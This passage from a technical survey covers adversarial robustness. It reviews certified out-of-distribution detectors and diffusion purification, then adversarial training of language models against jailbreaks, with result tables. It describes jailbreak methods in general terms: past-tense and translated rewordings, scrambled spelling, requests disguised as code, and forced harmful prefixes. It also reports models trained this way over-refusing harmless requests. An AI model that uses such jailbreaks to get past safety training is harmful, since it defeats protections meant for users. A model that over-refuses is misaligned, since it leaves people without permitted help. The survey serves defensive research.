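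Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two networks. A small network with certified training estimates p(in), the probability that an input is familiar. A full-sized classifier gives the probability of each label if it is. The system combines them as

```
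p(label) = p(in) · p(label if familiar) + (1 - p(in)) / K
```

where K is the number of classes. If the small network provably keeps p(in) below 0.2 throughout an outlier's ball, the combined confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, even if an attacker makes the large classifier completely certain. The combined system had 94.99% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as ordinary training.

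| Outliers for CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 0.01 | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | AUC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| Classrooms | 100.0% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Smooth noise | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |

The guarantees are a real improvement over a network trained for low confidence on unaltered outliers, whose AUC was between 0% and 2.7% when the same outliers were attacked. But they are still weak, because an AUC near 50% means that an attacked outlier gets more confidence than a familiar image about half the time, and the attack budget is only a third of the usual 8/255. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method gives a useful guarantee on how many attacked outliers would get past a practical threshold.

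Meinke and colleagues' design does solve the problem of confidence rising with distance. The last hidden layer of the small network produces only zeros and positive numbers, and they force all the weights after it to be negative. As an input moves away from the data along almost any straight line, the layer's outputs grow, so the score for "familiar" falls without limit and the confidence in every label approaches 1/K. They searched 100 times for a direction in which this fails and found none.

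Meinke and colleagues also retested ACET and ATOM, two earlier methods that use adversarial training with outliers, and found both much less robust than previously reported. Their retrained ACET had an AUC of 4.6% under attack on house numbers, while Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured 88.0% a year earlier with the same attack budget. Some of the difference may come from the new outlier images and network, and Meinke and colleagues found that ACET's training sometimes produces almost no robustness. But the attacks had also improved. A network trained to give the same answer all around an outlier can have a gradient of zero there, which stops PGD at once. A fair test needs several starting points, some attacks that don't use gradients, and an objective that matches the detector's own score.

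### Newer detectors

Certified detectors have not replaced adversarially trained ones. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified detectors can't compete with adversarially trained ones at a perturbation size of 8/255. *HALO* (2025) uses a toy problem with two classes and two regions of outliers to argue that adversarial training for classification alone doesn't protect the detector, so training must include attacks on both familiar inputs and outliers.

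Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, use artificial outliers instead of outlier images. They adversarially train a classifier, fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, and draw improbable points from these distributions as the outliers. The features then pass through a neural differential equation, a network that moves a point z continuously according to a learned rule. Training makes familiar features and outliers settle at separate stable points. Under the simple rule dz/dt = −(z − z*), for example, a perturbation away from the stable point z* shrinks to 0.7% of its original size after five units of time.

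In their tests, the attacker could alter both familiar images and outliers by up to 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUC was 80.1%, compared with 37.8% for earlier methods. With the datasets swapped, it was 67.0%, up from 29.0%. These are the best results here at the usual limit, and the tests included adaptive attacks. They still call for caution because a process that shrinks perturbations also shrinks gradients, as did the clean-up loops that Athalye and colleagues defeated. A large enough perturbation could also make an outlier settle at the wrong stable point.

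*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a smoother loss. It argues against treating attacked versions of familiar images as outliers, because the system then rejects inputs it could have classified. Confidence-calibrated training deliberately rejects attacked images.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a detector called ROSS that needs no retraining. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and computes an existing detection score for each. From these it takes the median, m, and the typical distance from the median, s:

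```
ROSS score = min(S, m) + max(0, m - S) · (1 + λ/s)
```

S is the level that 95% of familiar images exceed. Suppose S is 0.6, λ is 0.1 and the median is 0.8. The final score is then 1.2 if s is 0.05, but 0.9 if s is 0.2. The formula gives higher final scores to inputs whose scores are both high and steady, on the theory that outliers' scores fluctuate more under noise.

Stoica and colleagues report AUC up to 40 points higher than earlier methods under attack, whether the attacker tries to raise the score or lower it. They attribute this partly to medians not depending on a gradient. That argument is weak by itself, because attackers have beaten other randomised defences by averaging gradients over many draws. Nobody seems to have published an independent adaptive test of ROSS or of Mirzaei and Mathis's detector. ACET and ATOM did much worse under later attacks better adapted to them, so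 the newer figures are best treated as upper bounds.

### Kinds of outlier absent from training

Nobody can collect every kind of outlier in advance, so a useful detector has to generalise. Some protection does carry over. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an MNIST network with small colour photographs as outliers and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, then tested it on other kinds of picture:

| Outliers for MNIST | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | AUC, guaranteed |
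|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

Without any training on letters, the network separated unaltered letters from digits almost perfectly, but it mostly lost this ability under attack. Letters use the same pen strokes as digits, and an "l" can be indistinguishable from a 1, so the outliers most like the training data are the hardest to protect. The background classes of Sehwag and colleagues also protected unevenly against images from new sources.

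Mirzaei and Mathis warn that the choice of training outliers can bias a detector towards them. Their artificial outliers don't require collecting images, but depend on how well Gaussian distributions describe the classifier's features. A detector can also miss an image because its features look ordinary, as with the low-contrast digits that Zhang and colleagues could not separate by distance.

### Moving an input towards the data

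Purification alters every input to make it look more like the training data, then passes it to a classifier. PixelDefend, from 2017, and Defense-GAN, from 2018, did this with earlier kinds of generative model. Both performed poorly against the attacks by Athalye and colleagues.

Diffusion models brought the idea back. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in three steps:

```
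1. Add noise:   x_t = √a · x + √(1 - a) · noise
2. Denoise:     run the diffusion model backwards from x_t to a clean picture
3. Classify the clean picture
```

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the system adds more noise. The system needs to add enough noise to disrupt the adversarial perturbation without destroying the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

Suppose a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 in each pixel value. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes at most 0.06 after step 1, which is much smaller than the noise in any one pixel value. But the attacker chose the signs of all 3,072 changes, and along the perturbation's direction they add up to 0.06 × √3,072 = 3.3, about ten times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. The noise therefore doesn't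 erase a full-sized perturbation. The defence works only if the denoiser removes what remains, and an attacker who knows the denoiser can look for a perturbation that it will keep as part of the picture.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

Finding such a perturbation with PGD requires the gradient of the classifier's loss through dozens of denoising steps, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory by reconstructing the gradient with a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether this was the best way to attack the system, since the result depends on how well the solver performs.

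Later researchers computed the gradient more faithfully, for example by storing a few intermediate pictures and recalculating the rest. *DiffAttack* (2023), which also targets the intermediate pictures, beat the existing adaptive attacks on diffusion purification by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) calls the original test flawed and considers even some of its replacements insufficient. It gives these results for DiffPure at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10:

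| Steps of added noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

More noise makes the system more robust and less accurate. With 150 steps, its results are close to those of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. The RobustBench leader of spring 2026 has higher clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at the same budget. The attacks weren't identical, which could explain a gap of a few points but not one of 25.

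A purifier should be tested by attacking the exact system that would run in practice. The tester needs an accurate gradient through every step, enough random draws to average out the noise, and enough repetitions to show that more effort wouldn't lower the score much further. Meeting these requirements takes a lot of computation, and tests that use less tend to overstate the purifier's robustness.

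### Static, speckle and the grey 4

Rejection suits inputs like static, which have no correct label. It can also stop some attacks that add speckle to an ordinary digit, if the network's confidence falls as the perturbation grows. The user then gets no answer for a readable digit. That may be acceptable where a person can take over, but a car that rejects an image of a snow-covered stop sign still has to either stop or keep going.

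Purification is meant to return pictures perturbed by speckle to the data manifold. It cannot reject static as belonging to no class, and a generator trained on CIFAR-10 could even make static look more like a frog or a truck.

The grey 4 from the start of this report is the hardest case. It is valid and already lies on the manifold, so a detector would be wrong to reject it. A purifier trained on ordinary digits might remove the weakness by restoring the black background, much as rounding the pixels would. But if a digit has an unfamiliar shape, the purifier might redraw it as a more common one, because it learned from the same training images as the classifier and has the same gaps.

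## Does the same limit appear in language models?

Adversarial training of language models has a similar limit. A trained model may refuse a harmful request in one wording but comply when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it. Training on more varied wordings reduces the problem considerably. The comparison with images is loose, though, because researchers have no agreed measure of a small change to a sentence, and because the aim is a safe reply rather than an unchanged label.

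### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A chat model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it to refuse requests for help with things like fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give a harmful answer despite this training.

PGD doesn't work directly on text. A pixel value can rise from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no token a small step away from "cat". An attacker has to search through combinations of tokens, which takes too much computation to repeat at every training step. However, the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore attack the embeddings. They put an ε-ball around each token's embedding and take ten gradient steps towards a chosen harmful answer.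 With the perturbation δ held fixed, they then adjust the weights to minimise

```
log p(harmful answer | x + δ)  -  log p(refusal | x + δ)
```

The first term moves the model away from compliance, and the second moves it towards a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that." The first term could fall without bound as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so the method limits how far training reduces either term. One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything.

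Each attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes, while an earlier method that searched over tokens needed 2,565 forward and five backward passes. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, yet the trained models resisted real text attacks much better. In one comparison, an attack that uses a second language model to reword requests succeeded on 10% of 40 harmful tasks, compared with 40% when the model was trained with the token-search method. The same fine-tuning without perturbations gave no protection. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified, linear model, it derives an upper bound on the error under text attacks that falls as the training perturbations get larger.

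In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb activations, the numbers a network computes in its hidden layers, instead of inputs. They wanted to protect models against failures that developers haven't found, without needing an input that triggers them. Some perturbed activations can't arise from any real input, so training can reach beyond the failures a search over inputs would find. The method usually beat perturbing inputs or embeddings in their image and text tests, but they didn't test jailbreaks. They also found it sensitive to the choice of layer, and couldn't say what a given size of perturbation meant.

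Xhonneux and colleagues noticed an early sign that their training requests covered too few phrasings. Most were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The trained models refused harmful requests phrased this way but answered the same requests when they began with "Could you please". The token-search model even refused "Tell me a story", apparently because it had learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content.

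### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues argue that such failures have a different cause from the ones that better attacks can fix. Their argument amounts to splitting the population robust risk into three parts:

```
population risk =   loss that the training attack finds
                  + extra loss at worse points near the training prompts
                  + difference between the training prompts and all natural prompts
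```

Suppose the attack finds an average loss of 0.1, the true worst case near the training prompts averages 0.3, and the worst case near all natural prompts averages 1.5. A perfect attack during training would find the other 0.2 but not the remaining 1.2, which comes from wordings that aren't in the training set.

Prompts used to attack language models can be divided in a similar way. A string of odd characters optimised against one model often fails on others. But a natural rewording that gets a harmful answer from one model tends to work on others too, because developers train different models on much of the same text.

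To cover more natural prompts, Hu and colleagues generate them with a diffusion language model. This kind of model can fill in missing text anywhere, not just continue a prompt, so they give it the start of a harmful answer and have it write prompts that could have led to it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful tasks, try them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 per task that draw the most harmful replies. Then they perturb the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts and train as before, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. They call this method distributional adversarial training.

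A theorem supports the idea. If the robust loss always lies between −M and M, then

```
| population risk - risk on generated prompts |  ≤  2 · M · t
```

where t is the average total variation distance between natural and generated prompts that lead to the same harmful answer. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With t = 0.1, the risks differ by at most a tenth of the loss's whole range. But nobody has measured t. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples from the generator and a representative set of harmful answers, whereas training uses 16 selected prompts for each of 100 tasks. It explains why a better generator should help, and guarantees little about the trained models.

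### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, two openly available models with about 8 and 14 billion weights, and tested them on 100 harmful tasks. Most of their attacks made about a thousand attempts at each task, and an attack counted as successful if another model judged any reply harmful. In the table, "generated prompts" come from a diffusion language model, and "scrambled spelling" means random changes to letters and capitalization. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests resemble harmful ones, for example by asking how to "kill" a computer process.

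| Model and training | Generated prompts | Scrambled spelling | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 88% | 0% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Best earlier method | 77% | 2% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 23% | 88% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 32% | 0% | 36% | 46.4% |
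| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 98% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92% | 11% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Best earlier method | 75% | 0% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 14% | 2% | 18% | 46.4% |

Llama3-8B remains open to at least one attack on 88% of tasks whether it is trained with perturbed embeddings alone or with generated prompts alone. Training with perturbed embeddings protects it against scrambled spelling but not natural rewordings, and training with generated prompts does the reverse. This is the best evidence for the two sources of error, because fixing one barely reduces the other.

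The success rate of the generated-prompt attack on Llama3-8B also fell steadily, from 54% to 22%, as the number of training prompts per task rose from 1 to 16. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the table, perhaps partly because the models in this experiment also answered fewer harmless requests (about 40%). The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. Training on the 16 most effective prompts per task stopped the attack on 78% of tasks. Training on a single effective prompt per task stopped it on 46%, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective prompts.

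The gain in safety came with more refusals. Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of the harmless requests before training and 46.4% afterwards. The generated prompts don't seem to be the cause, since training on perturbed embeddings alone had the same effect. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

The attack that shows the largest difference between the methods uses prompts from a diffusion language model, as the training does. The test used different harmful tasks, but its prompts may have been similar in style to those used in training, so the results could overstate how well the method covers natural language in general.

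### A retest with a stronger attack

In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) retested the released models while developing a rival method. Most of their results were close to the published ones, but one attack, which uses a second language model to reword requests, was much stronger in their version.

| Model | Rewording attack, published → retest | Any attack, published → retest |
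|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 30% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama3-8B, distributional training | 8% → 38% | 36% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 45% → 92% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distributional training | 0% → 35% | 18% → 44% |

The retest confirms that distributional training helps, since two earlier defences for Llama3-8B failed on 96% and 98% of tasks in the same tests. It also suggests that generated prompts solved only part of the coverage problem. The rewording attack produces fluent requests much like the natural prompts the method is meant to cover, but their style comes from a different source.

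Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a second gap, in the replies. The trained Qwen model had learned to start a refusal but not to return to one after beginning a harmful answer. When they sampled 100,000 of its replies to harmful requests, 99.66% were the same sentence. They then forced the model to begin with the first few words of a harmful answer. After eight such tokens, it no longer refused directly. It mostly produced broken text, such as one word repeated endlessly, and complied in only a small share of cases.

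In their own method, a frozen copy of the model receives the plain request, while the model in training receives the attacked version and begins to answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the frozen copy's. The share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded fell to 14% for Qwen2.5-14B and 8% for Llama3-8B. These figures overstate the method's robustness in one respect, because training used the same families of attack as the test. The Qwen model also answered only 31.2% of the harmless requests, down from 84.0% before training. It refused 68% of those that used a word like "kill" in an innocent sense.

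### Does wider coverage explain the gains?

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared distributional training with three methods that perturb activations, on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Distributional training had the lowest average harmfulness score on every model, but only narrowly. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it scored 8.7, compared with 8.9 for the next best method and 29.4 for the original model (averages calculated from the paper's results for seven attacks). It gave little protection when attackers disguised a request as a programming problem, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 23.3 to 19.4. The tests left out the generated-prompt attack, on which distributional training has its largest advantage, and measured average harm rather than whether any attempt succeeded.

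Chen and colleagues looked for variety inside the model instead of in the prompts. They searched for 512 directions in which to push an early layer's activations, so that each had a strong and different effect on a later layer. Different directions produced role-play, computer code or replies in other languages. Training against all of them lowered the score for disguised programming problems to 6.3. Training against the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training against all 512, and much better than training against one. They conclude that variety matters more than number, but they didn't test 64 similar directions, which would have been a proper check of this.

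*CHASE* (2026) also supports the case for coverage. It trained the same model in the same way on two sets of attacks. Training on prompts from one rewording attack worked well against that attack but poorly against others, and reduced harmful replies by 28.6% on average. Training on prompts that an attacking model had discovered by reinforcement learning reduced harmful replies by 43.2%.

However, some defences seem to need much less variety. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents one that learns to select and rescale certain attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between tokens. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% after training on plain requests and two families of attack. These are averages over attacks, so they may hide tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Still, the result suggests that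 how much coverage a model needs depends on what the training changes, as well as on the prompts.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The usual limits on how much an attack can change an image are meant to keep its true label the same, but prompts have no equivalent. Replacing one word can turn a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person, while translating a prompt can replace every word and keep the meaning. Hu and colleagues let the attack move each embedding a distance of up to 10 million, which is effectively no limit, and restricted only its number of steps.

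Without a meaningful radius, the two sources of error are hard to distinguish. A large perturbation to one prompt could have the same effect inside the model as a different wording, and so also improve coverage. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports evidence of this for activations. Training with adversarial perturbations soon covered much more of the range of activations that real jailbreaks produce, while coverage stayed low without them.

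The goals also differ. An image classifier has to label each image correctly throughout the ball of allowed changes around it, so it fails if it gives every image the same label. A language model that refuses every request would score perfectly against jailbreaks. Attack success rates for language models therefore mean little unless the same test also reports how many harmless requests the model answers. These rates also can't be compared with those for image classifiers, because a task counts as broken if one of thousands of attempts succeeds, and another model, which can be wrong, judges the replies.

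A harmful request in the past tense is, like the grey 4, a valid input that the training examples cover poorly. But the language model fails on it without any perturbation, so this is an ordinary failure to generalise rather than a blind spot. To look for blind spots, researchers could collect unusual wordings that a model refuses, add the same kind of optimised text to each, and check whether the attack succeeds more often than on familiar wordings. Hu and colleagues didn't run this test or sort prompts by distance from the training set, the way Zhang and colleagues sorted images. The results from Hu's group show that a model is weaker when its training lacks some wordings, but not that its resistance to small perturbations declines as prompts get further from the training data.
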